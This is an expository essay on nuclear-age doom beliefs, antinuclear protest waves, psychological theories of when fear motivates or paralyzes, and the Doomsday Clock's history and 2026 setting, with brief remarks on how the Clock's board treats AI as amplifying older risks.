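# Nuclear fear, resignation and protest: the Doomsday Clock, the antinuclear movements and what they suggest about AI

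## What people feared in the nuclear age, and how they responded

In August 1945, the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, killing between 150,000 and 246,000 people. From then until the Cold War ended around 1990, many people in the United States, Europe and elsewhere expected to die in a nuclear war. *Doom belief* here means the expectation that a catastrophe will probably kill oneself or most people. Most of those who held it went on with their lives and did nothing about it, but some despaired, and millions joined protest movements. Historians and psychologists have long tried to explain why people responded so differently. People who expect a disaster from artificial intelligence are now asking the same question, unsure whether voicing their fear will move others to act or paralyze them.

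### From the atomic bomb to the missile

The bombs of 1945 got their energy from splitting heavy atoms and had a force of roughly ten to twenty thousand tons of TNT. They were terrible weapons, but limited enough that people could still picture an atomic war as a faster version of the Second World War. A bomb like Hiroshima's, exploded on the ground, would destroy about one percent of the area of New York City, according to *Atomic Obsession*, in which the political scientist Mueller (2010) argues that people have feared nuclear weapons far too much. In 1949 the physicist Ralph Lapp estimated that it would take 75 atomic bombs to repeat the damage that Allied bombers had done to Germany.

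The hydrogen bomb, which the United States first tested in 1952 and the Soviet Union soon after, made that picture obsolete. It uses an atomic bomb to make light atoms fuse, and its force can exceed that of a million tons of TNT. By Mueller's figures, a bomb a hundred times as strong wrecks things out to only about six times the distance, or some 36 times the area. Fallout was the bigger change. A nuclear explosion near the ground sucks up earth and makes it radioactive, and this earth falls over days and weeks wherever the wind carries it. The historian Boyer (1984) recounts in *From Activism to Apathy* that an American test series in 1954 spread radioactive ash over seven thousand square miles of the Pacific and brought illness and death to Japanese fishermen 85 miles away. By 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, was turning up in wheat and milk, so even in peacetime people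 far from any target had something to fear.

In the later 1950s both superpowers developed missiles that could carry a hydrogen bomb to another continent in about half an hour, while bombers had needed hours. Neither side could recall a missile after launch or reliably stop an incoming one. Leaders might have only minutes to decide whether a warning of attack was real.

Numbers did the rest. The United States had around 18,000 nuclear weapons in 1960, and its war plan would have killed hundreds of millions of people, according to The Economist's *What would nuclear war look like in the 21st century?*, a review of two books on the subject. (The review puts 275 million dead in the Soviet Union in the first hour alone. That is more people than lived there, so only the order of magnitude deserves trust.)

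From about this point, people could imagine human extinction. In Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957) and its 1959 film adaptation, the last people alive wait in Melbourne for a radioactive cloud from a war in the north. In the 1980s scientists described a second way a war might cause extinction, in which smoke from burning cities would darken and cool the earth. In *The Demon-Haunted World*, the astronomer Sagan (1996) thought hydrogen bombs were far more capable than atomic bombs of causing this "nuclear winter." Whether fallout or nuclear winter would have killed everyone is still disputed. Sagan called nuclear winter perhaps the most controversial scientific debate he had taken part in, and Mueller regards most talk of destroying the planet as hyperbole. But reasonable people could believe that a nuclear war would kill everyone, which is what matters for studying how people behaved.

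### Deterrence

Governments responded to the danger with deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. The strategist Bernard Brodie worked out the essentials in 1946, and Robert McNamara, the American secretary of defense, made the idea the public basis of policy in the 1960s. If each side hides or protects enough weapons to destroy the attacker's society even after a surprise attack, striking first means, in McNamara's words of 1967, "the certainty of suicide to the aggressor," and so neither side strikes.

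The theory of deterrence could reassure ordinary citizens or frighten them. If it was right, more missiles did not necessarily mean more danger, and Boyer lists the theory among the reasons Americans stopped worrying in the later 1960s. But a threat deters only if the other side believes it, so a government had to be ready to kill tens of millions of people. A technical fault or a misread signal could also start a nuclear war that nobody wanted.

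### Three waves of protest

The historian Wittner (2009), in *Disarmament movement lessons from yesteryear*, counts three waves of protest against nuclear weapons. Their approximate dates and the gaps between them are as follows.

| Years | Weapons and politics | Protest |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1947 | The United States alone has the bomb | Atomic scientists, pacifists and advocates of world government call for international control |
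| 1948–1956 | The Cold War hardens; the Soviet Union tests a bomb in 1949; hydrogen bombs follow | The first movement fades |
| 1957–1963 | Fallout from tests; crises over Berlin and Cuba; a treaty of 1963 bans tests above ground | Ban-the-bomb groups campaign against testing |
| 1964–1978 | Relations ease and the powers sign arms control treaties; the arsenals keep growing | Activists turn to the Vietnam War; disarmament groups shrink, then begin to revive from 1975 |
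| 1979–1987 | NATO decides to base new missiles in Europe; the INF Treaty of 1987 eliminates the superpowers' ground-launched intermediate-range missiles | Mass demonstrations in Western Europe; an American campaign for a "freeze" on both sides' weapons |

The long lull in protest after 1963 needs explaining at least as much as the protests before and after it. American magazines ran more than 400 articles a year on nuclear topics from 1961 to 1963 and about 120 in 1967, by Mueller's counts from a standard index. The average was 71 a year from 1972 to 1978, but the count reached 665 in 1983. The danger, if measured by weapons, did not fall with the coverage after 1963. The United States conducted more nuclear tests in the five years after the 1963 test ban than in the five years before, since the treaty allowed them underground, and it later fitted its missiles with several warheads each.

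Boyer gives five reasons for the quiet. The treaties gave an appearance of progress. Testing had moved underground, which put the weapons out of sight. Enthusiasm for nuclear power made the atom seem more benign. Strategy had become the business of specialists, who said deterrence would hold. Finally, the Vietnam War and the new student left drew activists away from the nuclear issue. When the board of SANE, the leading American test-ban group, met in July 1966, nuclear disarmament was ninth on an agenda that otherwise dealt with Vietnam and related matters.

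Mueller concludes that nuclear fear has followed political tension far more closely than the size of the arsenals. That fits the record well, though tension alone does not produce a movement. Wittner (2003), in *The Forgotten Years of the World Nuclear Disarmament Movement, 1975–78*, finds that activists were already beginning to mobilize before NATO's missile decision of December 1979. The usual account traces the protests of the 1980s to that decision or to the superpower confrontation of those years.

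### Forecasts of war

Throughout these years prominent people predicted nuclear war, often with little doubt. The American diplomat Joseph Grew concluded in 1945 that a future war with the Soviet Union was "as certain as anything in this world." In 1950 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that, barring something unforeseeable, the century would end in human extinction, a collapse of civilization, or a world government. None of the three happened (UnHerd, 2021).

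C. P. Snow, the British novelist and scientist, warned in 1960 that unless the powers accepted some restriction on nuclear arms, "within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off." He called this a certainty and, as Mueller quotes him, insisted that he was speaking as responsibly as he could. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki.

Snow had attached a condition, though, and the world partly met it. The treaty of 1963 restricted testing, even if the arms race went on. A defender could argue that warnings like Snow's helped to bring about the treaty, and that the treaty and the thaw around it made war less likely. People who give such warnings hope to prevent what they predict. The absence of war therefore does not by itself show that Snow misjudged the danger, because he forecast war if the world took no notice, and we cannot know what would have happened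 in that case.

Anyone whose prophecy fails can use this defense, so it needs evidence that warnings changed what governments did. Wittner thinks there is plenty. He argues that public opinion, driven by the disarmament movement, was the critical factor in nuclear restraint, according to the Wilson Center's summary of his book *Confronting the Bomb*. He cites McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, who recalled that fear of the public reaction, above all at home, kept nuclear weapons out of the Vietnam War. Mueller thinks military reasons are enough to explain this restraint, because planners could seldom identify a target that ordinary weapons would not destroy about as well. He also thinks that the great powers, having fought the Second World War, would have avoided a third even without the bomb.

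From 1963 to the late 1970s, far fewer people were warning the public, and there was no nuclear war then either. This counts against the idea that constant alarm kept the peace, but it is consistent with the more modest claim that earlier alarm led to treaties and inhibitions that outlasted it.

Luck may also have played a part. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. In *Wasn't Attlee wrong?*, an online discussion of a grim memorandum that the British prime minister Clement Attlee wrote in August 1945, one participant distinguishes a strategy that worked from one that merely didn't end in catastrophe.

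The absence of nuclear war between 1945 and 1990 is strong evidence against the view that war was nearly certain whatever people did, but rather weak evidence against the view that it was a serious risk. If the chance of war had been 10 percent every year, the world would have had less than a 1 percent chance of avoiding it for those 45 years. At 2 percent a year, the world's chance of avoiding it would have been about 40 percent.

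### Fatalism, despair, inattention and activism

Some people thought nuclear war was nearly certain whatever anyone did. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" toward a strategic nuclear war, and added, "I do not believe that anything can be done to prevent it." A warning may help prevent what it predicts, but Morgenthau's prediction can hardly be defended that way, since he thought prevention was impossible. His position is fatalism, the belief that nothing people do will affect whether the catastrophe comes. Fatalists need not be gloomy, since the term also covers people who leave the matter to God and sleep well.

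Despair is the darker and more specific belief that annihilation is coming, so there is no point in planning or acting. Inattention means seldom thinking about the subject. An inattentive person may tell a pollster that war is likely and then not think about it again for a month. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton attributed much of this to "psychic numbing," a shutting off of feeling in the face of mass death. Boyer finds the idea suggestive but too uniform to explain why public concern repeatedly rose and faded, and he grants that some of the calm after 1963 had a rational basis.

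Activism (joining, marching, lobbying, giving money) does not show what the activist expects to happen. People can march against a war they think is unlikely or one they think is almost certain.

Observers confuse fatalism, despair and inattention because people in all three groups mostly take no part in protests. Quite different things might move them to act. A frightening fact could prompt someone who has not been thinking about the bomb, but make things worse for someone who thinks of little else and sees no way out.

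Some officials in the Eisenhower administration feared that the film of *On the Beach* would paralyze its viewers, while others feared that it would stir them up. At a cabinet meeting in December 1959, the civil defense director, Leo Hoegh, complained that it produced "a feeling of utter hopelessness" and so undermined efforts to get people to prepare. In an analysis, the State Department and the United States Information Agency worried instead that the film's emotional appeal for banning nuclear weapons might lead audiences to think in terms of "radical solutions." Boyer, who found both documents, mentions no survey of viewers behind either opinion.

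### Telling motivation from paralysis

Activists often say that fear moved them to act, and many of them are surely right. But their accounts are weak evidence that fear leads to protest, because they leave out equally frightened people who stayed home. Stronger evidence would show that people who already expected catastrophe went on to act more often than otherwise similar people who did not expect it. The belief has to come first because people who join a movement read its pamphlets, which can raise their estimate of the danger. Political crises also make the effect of fear hard to isolate, since a crisis can frighten the public and give organizers an opportunity in the same month. The cleanest test would be an experiment that raises the expectation of war in randomly chosen people and records months later what they have done, rather than what they said they intended to do.

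Claims that fear paralyzed people need the same care. Widespread fear and little protest are not enough to show paralysis, because most people without any fear do not protest either. Stronger evidence would be that people with the strongest doom beliefs did less than people with moderate ones, or that the same individuals gave things up as their expectation of war grew. It also matters whether they had *political efficacy*, the belief that citizens, oneself included, can influence what governments do. Someone who thinks no government has ever listened to him may not protest against nuclear weapons for that reason, and would not protest about taxes either.

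No single kind of evidence meets all these demands. Psychologists have theories about when fear should lead to action and when to resignation. The record of public warnings, such as the Doomsday Clock, and of official reassurances shows what people heard, but much less about how they interpreted it. Histories of the movements, and of President Ronald Reagan, who talked of Armageddon and came to favor abolishing nuclear weapons, can trace events closely, but historians tend to choose cases in which something happened. Surveys of adults and children include the great majority who never joined a movement. Comparisons of activists with bystanders who worried just as much come closer to isolating what set the activists apart. The studies closest to experiments looked at people before and after they watched *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack, and at people who heard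 frightening lectures or attended workshops meant to turn despair into action.

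## Theories of when fear leads to action and when to resignation

Psychologists and sociologists have proposed at least five explanations for why many people expected a nuclear war but few tried to prevent one. Some attribute this to fear itself, some to people's beliefs about what works, and some to factors outside the mind. The theories also have contradictory implications for organizers, since a more frightening pamphlet would win recruits according to one theory and lose them according to another.

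### Two meanings of numbing

Lifton took the idea of psychic numbing from survivors of Hiroshima, who told him they had very quickly "ceased to feel." Numbness helped them keep functioning among the dead. He later extended the idea to people who had never seen a bomb. In an interview about the war in Ukraine, Carroll and Lifton discuss why long stretches of complacency follow each peak of nuclear fear, which Lifton attributes to numbing.

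Lifton thinks nuclear war invites numbing because nothing in experience resembles it. People can imagine the world going on without them, which is why they buy life insurance and write wills. But in *Images of Nuclear War and Human Destruction*, Lifton (1987) argues that a world with no people in it defies the imagination, so the mind turns away. In another interview, Columbia University's *Dr. Robert Jay Lifton*, he grants that officials tried to calm the public, but he does not mainly blame propaganda because he thinks numbing would have occurred anyway. He says the fear moved outside awareness rather than disappearing.

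Lifton thought the image of extinction could make the mind rebel as well as shut down, so he wanted people to confront it. He also credited protest movements with helping people break out of numbing. The simple version of his theory, that more horror brings more shutdown, leaves out both points. The full theory predicts that horror will silence someone who faces it alone with nothing to do, but may rouse someone who faces it in company.

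The theory is hard to test because calm can be interpreted as buried fear and alarm as fear breaking through, so either can seem to support it. Better evidence would be signs that people actively avoid the fear, such as remembering less of a film the more horrible it is, or having a racing pulse while reporting that they feel nothing.

The psychologist Paul Slovic uses the same term for something else. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996) asked people how many lives a medical treatment would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. About two thirds of them demanded more when the disease killed more. Their median answer was 9,000 lives for a disease with 15,000 deaths a year, and 100,000 lives for one with 290,000, as if each life counted for less when more people were dying. They call this "psychophysical numbing" and expressly distinguish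 it from Lifton's idea. It doesn't involve suppressed terror, and resembles the way a lamp seems to add less light to a bright room than to a dark one.

The distinction did not last. In *If I look at the mass I will never act*, an essay first published in 2007, Slovic (2023) uses "psychic numbing", a term in the essay's subtitle, to mean insensitivity to large numbers of victims. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, a 2026 study of American support for nuclear strikes, uses the term the same way. In one experiment Slovic describes, people gave far more to a named hungry girl in Mali than to a cause presented as millions of hungry people, and adding the statistics to the girl's story reduced the gifts. If this insensitivity kept people quiet about the bomb, raising the forecast from 100 million dead to 200 million would have done little to change that, but a single victim's story might have done a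 lot.

### Learned helplessness

In 1967 the psychologists Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave electric shocks to dogs in harnesses. Some dogs could end the shocks by pressing a panel, while others received the same shocks but could not stop them. The experimenters later put the dogs in a box where jumping a low barrier would end the shock. The dogs that had been able to stop the earlier shocks soon learned to jump, but most of the others gave up and took the shocks. Since both groups had received the same shocks in the harness, the difference came from the lack of control.

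Applied to citizens, the theory is that people stop trying once they learn that their efforts change nothing. Unlike fatalism, this kind of resignation requires a history of failure. If the theory is right, the most passive people will be those who once marched or lobbied and lost, and they will be passive about other causes too.

Learned helplessness doesn't explain the lull after 1963 well, since the lull followed a partial victory and many activists moved on to opposing the Vietnam War instead of giving up. Most citizens had also never tried anything that could fail, though they may have learned helplessness from watching others or from their own dealings with government. In 2016 Maier and Seligman reversed their theory, concluding that animals become passive under prolonged shock without learning to, and have to learn that they can control it. If people are at all similar, activism needs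 more explanation than resignation does.

### Fear appeals: controlling the danger or the fear

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change behavior by describing a frightening outcome. *Appeal to fear in health care* recounts that in 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described three defensive reactions to such messages: people stop paying attention, turn against the messenger, or play down the threat and forget the message.

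Ronald Rogers tried to specify when a fear appeal works. His 1975 protection motivation theory, as Newcastle University's *Protection Motivation Theory* explains, starts from three beliefs: how bad the event would be, how likely it is, and how well the recommended response would prevent it. Rogers held that these beliefs multiply, so if any one is zero, motivation is zero. In 1983 he dropped the multiplication and added self-efficacy, a person's confidence that they can carry out the response, along with the costs of responding and the rewards of carrying on as before. Maddux and Rogers (1983), in *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy*, had tested the new version on 153 student smokers and found support for self-efficacy as a fourth component.

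Rogers's theory explains why people might fail to act, but not why a scarier message would make them act less. The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed an explanation, the extended parallel process model, in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) describes its steps. People first judge the threat. If it seems trivial or remote, they stop there and do nothing. If it seems serious, they consider whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out, which together make up its perceived efficacy. If they think it would work and they could do it, they try to control the danger, for instance by putting on sunscreen. Otherwise they control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the risk or deciding that someone is manipulating them. The greater the perceived threat, the stronger either reaction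 is.

Witte's "critical point" is the level at which threat begins to outweigh efficacy. People with high efficacy never reach it, so for them more threat means more action. People with very low efficacy reach it at once. Those in between do more as the threat grows, until it suddenly looks insurmountable and they give up. The same person might therefore respond to a worrying leaflet but throw away a terrifying one. Witte places fallout from nuclear weapons among the hazards that people see as high in threat and low in efficacy, for which her model predicts denial and avoidance.

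Witte, writing for officials who manage risks, lists angry protest by people living beside a nuclear reactor as a way of controlling fear, along with denial. A peace group would call the same protest an attempt to control the danger. Researchers who apply the model to protest therefore have to decide in advance which responses count as controlling the danger. Threat and efficacy also have no natural common unit, so where the critical point falls depends on how a researcher scales them.

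### Inattention

Most people ignore most of politics. The economist Anthony Downs gave the standard reason in 1957: one vote almost never decides an election, so studying public affairs is rarely worth the effort. On this view, inaction on nuclear weapons needs no special explanation.

Witte gives a good example, though she uses it to make a different point. In 1988 American health and environmental authorities announced that 80 million households should test for radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground and can cause lung cancer. The test was cheap and simple, but hardly anyone did it. It seems unlikely that people ignored the advice because their horror was too great to feel.

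*Mythology and Nuclear Strategy*, an essay in the journal *Dialogue*, calls psychic numbing the obvious reason so few Americans understood terms like "counterforce," which means aiming at the enemy's weapons rather than cities. But few people can define the basic terms of monetary policy either, and no one attributes that to repression.

The inattention theory predicts that concern will rise and fall with the news and that reminders will produce somewhat more action, never less. It also predicts that people who ignore nuclear weapons will ignore other political issues, such as taxes and schools. Someone who is active on every issue except nuclear weapons would be better evidence for numbing.

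### Organizations and political openings

Many sociologists think that fears and grievances are nearly always plentiful, and that protest depends on mobilization, which is scarcer. Mobilization is the process by which organizations turn sympathizers into people who take part. Movements need it because of a problem the economist Mancur Olson identified in 1965. If a campaign succeeds, everyone benefits, including those who stayed home, so a self-interested person will let others do the work. Members help by recruiting their friends, and churches and unions by providing halls and mailing lists.

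Doug McAdam's political-process theory, which he developed in 1982 to explain the black civil rights movement, adds the political opening, a change such as a split among leaders that gives protest a better chance. His third condition is a shared belief that action can succeed, which brings his theory closer to Witte's. The two differ mainly on the role of fear. In the sociological account, fear can stay level while protest grows tenfold, and if two towns are equally frightened, the one with an active church group will send busloads of protesters.

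Fear can also fail to lead to action because there is no political opening. The psychiatrist Frank (1986), in *The Nuclear Arms Race and the Psychology of Power*, wrote that marches by millions had not appreciably affected the arms race, because every new weapon quickly gains the backing of scientists, firms and officers. He added that appeals to fear and compassion don't move leaders, who see the people making them as cowards and sentimentalists. If Frank was right, frightened citizens who stayed home may have been realistic rather than numb or helpless. But the superpowers signed the INF Treaty the following year, which at least shows that the arms race was less automatic than he supposed, whatever part protest played.

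### A worked example

Suppose Anna and Ben both put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three. Anna thinks a mass movement could cut that chance by a tenth, to 30 percent, while Ben thinks nothing could change it. Let the severity of the war be 1, its probability 1/3, and the efficacy of a movement 0.1 for Anna and 0 for Ben. A multiplicative model calculates a person's motivation as the product of these three numbers, and an additive model calculates it as their sum. Now suppose a frightening lecture persuades both of them that the chance of war is two in three, but doesn't change their views of what a movement could do.

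| | Anna, before | Anna, after | Ben, before | Ben, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative | 0.033 | 0.067 | 0 | 0 |
| Additive | 1.43 | 1.77 | 1.33 | 1.67 |

The two rows use different scales, so only values within the same row can be compared. In the multiplicative model, the lecture doubles Anna's motivation but has little or no effect on Ben's. In the additive model, it raises both by the same amount, and Ben is nearly as ready to march as Anna. Giving efficacy more weight in this model would widen the gap between them, but the lecture would still increase Ben's motivation. In Witte's model, the lecture could instead make Ben avoid the subject altogether.

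Rogers (1985), in *Attitude Change and Information Integration in Fear Appeals*, tested the two rules by giving 89 students descriptions of a hypothetical danger, varying how bad and how likely it was and how well the precaution worked. The students' intentions fitted the additive rule, not the multiplicative one. That is some evidence against the idea that fear is useless without hope, but Rogers cautioned that people are less logical about real dangers. An additive rule might also hold for precautions that work fairly well but fail for one that people think is worthless.

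Even Anna's motivation is puzzling. If the movement has a million members, each one lowers the chance of war by an average of one in 30 million. That improves Anna's own safety about as much as avoiding a drive of a few miles, so driving to a rally might add more risk than her participation removes. A multiplicative model that used her own efficacy instead of the movement's would predict that almost nobody joins, yet millions did.

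She has a much better reason if she counts other people. If a war would kill 300 million, cutting its probability by one in 30 million saves ten lives on average. But according to Slovic, our feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake. He quotes the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi on nuclear war: "I am unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million." So those who joined probably had other motives too, such as duty, anger, or a friend who was going, or they thought about what the group could do and never worked out their own share.

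### What experiments on fear appeals have found

Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on fear appeals, mostly about health. These messages frighten people. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) pooled experiments on road safety and found a large effect on fear (a correlation of 0.64).

Whether frightened people then follow the message's advice is more controversial. *Misinformation lingers in memory* summarizes two meta-analyses, studies that pool the results of many others. Kim Witte and Mike Allen found in 2000 that fear appeals can change behavior as long as people believe they can protect themselves. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues found in 2015 that fear appeals improve attitudes, intentions and behavior, with a modest average effect of about 0.3 standard deviations. They identified no circumstances in which the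 appeals backfired, which counts against the claim that horror generally makes people shut down.

Individual studies have found that fear appeals can backfire. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes one in which pictures of sick children strengthened parents' false belief that vaccines cause autism. *Going with the Grain of Cognition* accepts that fear appeals work overall but warns that defensive reactions may be most common among the people most at risk. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports a continuing disagreement among researchers, in which some critics hold that the appeals work only in very rare cases.

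Most of this evidence concerns what people say they will do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review, covered 54 articles and found mostly favorable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behavior, and it found that a frightening flipchart led to no more tetanus vaccinations than a plain one.

A vaccination also differs from a peace movement because it takes one visit and protects the person vaccinated, while a movement needs years of effort and succeeds only if many others join. Fear appeals seem to work better when they recommend something people have to do only once. The health experiments therefore support taking efficacy seriously, but they provide little evidence of how much fear would help bring people to a march. A few researchers later tested these theories directly on antinuclear intentions.

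We cannot tell from theory alone how many people were like Anna and how many were like Ben, or whether activists believed in their power before they joined or came to believe in it by joining. The explanations are compatible, since one person may have been numb while a neighbor was just busy, but they lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | Effect of a more frightening message | Finding that would favor it |
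|---|---|---|
| Psychic numbing (Lifton) | Isolated people shut down | Signs of active avoidance that grow with the horror |
| Insensitivity to numbers (Slovic) | Higher death tolls add little | One victim's story moves people more than millions of deaths |
| Learned helplessness | Little, after repeated failure | Defeated activists are more passive than people who never tried |
| Protection motivation, 1975 version | More action, unless efficacy is zero | Fear and efficacy matter only in combination |
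| Extended parallel process model | More action if efficacy is high, more avoidance if it is low | The same message has opposite effects on the two groups |
| Inattention | Slightly more action while the reminder lasts | People who ignore the bomb ignore other issues too |
| Political process | Little without organizations or an opening | Protest rises and falls while fear stays level |

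## The Doomsday Clock: how it is set and what it has achieved

The Doomsday Clock is a picture of a clock face on which midnight stands for a global catastrophe caused by people. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine and nonprofit organization in Chicago, has published it since 1947 and has moved its hands 27 times. Because few public warnings about nuclear war have run for so long, the Clock's record offers evidence on whether such a warning can be accurate and whether it gets anyone to act.

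### From a magazine cover to a yearly verdict

Chicago scientists who had helped to build the atomic bomb founded the Bulletin in 1945 as part of their campaign to control the new weapons. In 1947 their newsletter became a magazine and needed a cover. John Mecklin, the Bulletin's current editor, explains in National Geographic's *The atomic scientists' Doomsday Clock is now 75* that the editors feared neither politicians nor the public understood that these weapons could end civilization. The artist Martyl Langsdorf, who was married to a physicist from the bomb project, drew them a clock to suggest urgency. She chose the first setting, seven minutes to midnight, for its appearance rather than from any estimate. WBHM's *The Doomsday Clock has never been closer to metaphorical midnight* (2025) quotes her explanation that "it looked good to my eye."

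Eugene Rabinowitch, the magazine's founding editor, first moved the hands in 1949, setting them to three minutes to midnight after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb. He took advice from experts but made the decision himself until he died in 1973. A committee, now called the Science and Security Board, then took over. It consults a board of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates.

*100 seconds to midnight* (Brazil, 2020) describes how the clock is set. Each November the board's members, 19 of them in 2020, meet in Chicago for a day and a half. They discuss whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than a year earlier, and how the risk compares with all the years since 1947. They then draft a statement, which the Bulletin publishes in January with the new time. The board doesn't use a formula to set the time. "It's really a judgement," said Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's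 president.

The table gives some of the main settings, with reasons drawn mostly from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*.

| Year | Time to midnight | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | Langsdorf's design |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | Both superpowers have tested hydrogen bombs |
| 1960 | 7 minutes | The superpowers avoid direct confrontation in regional conflicts, and their scientists begin to meet |
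| 1963 | 12 minutes | A treaty bans nuclear tests above ground |
| 1984 | 3 minutes | Talks between the superpowers have almost stopped; the United States plans a missile defense in space |
| 1988 | 6 minutes | The INF Treaty |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | The Cold War is over, and a new treaty cuts long-range arsenals |
| 2007 | 5 minutes | North Korea has tested a nuclear weapon; climate change counts for the first time |
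| 2026 (January 27) | 85 seconds | More aggressive great powers, an expiring arms treaty, climate change, biological threats, AI |

Through 1991 the hands moved toward midnight seven times and away from it seven times. Since then they have moved toward it twelve times and away only once, by a minute in 2010. The moves have also become smaller. Every move before 2017 was at least a minute, but the 2025 move was one second.

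### What the 2026 statement says about AI

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the board blames the new setting on a "failure of leadership" and treats AI as one of several dangers. The United States, Russia and China are building AI into their armed forces. AI might also help someone design a pathogen that people have no defense against, or flood public debate with falsehoods, making every other threat harder to deal with. The board criticizes the Trump administration for revoking an executive order on AI safety. It asks the three countries to discuss guidelines for military AI, especially in the systems that control nuclear weapons.

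*Disruptive technologies* (2026), a companion text from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, covers nuclear command in more detail. The head of US Strategic Command had said that a human would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, but that AI could conceivably become part of the systems that inform that decision. The board responds that relying too heavily on systems whose workings nobody can see could be seriously dangerous even with a human in charge.

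Neither text mentions an AI that escapes human control, which is what many people with doom beliefs about AI fear most. Both describe AI mainly as making older dangers worse. The 85-second setting is therefore a poor guide to how likely the board thinks an AI takeover is, or whether it has a view on this.

### The Clock as a forecast

Nobody can score the Clock's accuracy as they would a forecaster's, because no setting comes with a probability or a date. The scale is also undefined. If danger were inversely proportional to the time left, the 2026 setting would mean twelve times the danger of late 1991 and almost five times that of October 1962. The board doesn't claim this, but it doesn't offer another way to read the scale.

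It does rank the years, however. In 2020 it called the world more dangerous than ever before, "even at the height of the Cold War." The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the superpowers came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, is the obvious challenge to that ranking. On October 24 the chemist Harrison Brown began a guest editorial for the Bulletin on a flight to Washington, unsure whether it would appear. "Midnight is upon us," he wrote, according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Doomsday Clock Panel To Set Risk of Global Catastrophe*. Wargowski (2022) notes in *Deja vu and nuclear roulette* that the Clock still stood at seven minutes to midnight when the Bulletin published the editorial. The Clock next moved a year after the crisis, away from midnight.

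The usual excuse for leaving the Clock unchanged is that the crisis ended before anyone outside government knew enough to judge it. Transcend gives this explanation in a Q&A about the Clock, and even UnHerd's hostile essay *It's time for the doom mongers to clock off* (2020) accepts that the crisis was too quick. Rabinowitch's defense was more ambitious. He wrote that the Clock was "not a gauge to register the ups and downs of the international power struggle" but a sign of basic changes in a continuous danger. By that standard, he was right to ignore a crisis that lasted thirteen days.

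The same standard makes the rest of the 1960s harder to explain. By the Clock, this was the safest period before the 1990s, yet it was also when a nuclear war that devastated both sides first became possible, as Airminded's *Five to* (2007) points out. In 1953, when the hands stood at two minutes to midnight, the Soviet Union had few weapons that could reach the United States. The Clock's 1960s settings could be defended on the grounds that treaties and a hotline between Washington and Moscow may have made war less likely, even as larger arsenals made it deadlier. But the Clock combines the likelihood of a catastrophe with its size, so readers cannot tell which of the two has changed.

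The board also must rely on public information. UnHerd's essay mentions Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who argued against firing a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban crisis, and the 1983 false alarm involving Stanislav Petrov. Both episodes were secret, so neither could affect the Clock at the time. The board moves the Clock mostly in response to treaties, weapons tests, wars and speeches, which may be only loosely related to the chance of an accident.

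It can be hard to tell how even public events affect the clock's setting. Bronson says in The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock* that the board didn't move the hands when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 because it had already taken the rising tensions into account. Eleven months later it moved them forward ten seconds, largely because of the war. Both decisions make sense if the war turned out to be more dangerous than the board had expected, but outsiders can't check this because the board doesn't publish how much each danger contributes to the setting.

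That omission matters more now that the Clock covers climate change, biology and AI as well as nuclear weapons. By Brazil's figures, the world had more than 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and almost 13,900 in 2019, but the Clock was closer to midnight in 2020 than in 1984. Fewer warheads need not mean less risk, but a reader who sees only the Clock cannot tell whether the nuclear danger has grown or other dangers have been added. The physicist Stuart Parkinson, who heads the British group Scientists for Global Responsibility, told Brazil he would prefer a separate traffic light or five-point rating for each issue.

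Bronson concedes that the Clock is a blunt instrument and thinks this is why people talk about it. The Bulletin compares itself to a doctor who weighs many symptoms before making a diagnosis. Its current president, Alexandra Bell, says in Medill's *Doomsday Clock moves to 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) that the Clock "does not predict the future." This is a fair answer to the complaint that midnight never came, but it also means that outsiders can't test the Clock's accuracy as they could test a doctor's diagnosis.

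The charge of political bias, which comes mostly from the right, is weaker. Bronson replies that the hands have moved both ways under presidents of both parties. The dates support her, since six of the eight moves away from midnight came under Republicans.

### The Clock as a motivator

If the Clock is a call to act, its accuracy matters less than what people do in response. One of the Bulletin's founders spoke of preserving civilization "by scaring men into rationality," a phrase that the psychologist Steven Pinker cites in criticizing the Clock. The organization now insists that it wants to spur action rather than spread fear, according to the University of Chicago's *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026). But when Brazil suggested to Bronson that the Clock was a scare tactic, she laughed and said, "That's fair, it's called the Doomsday Clock!"

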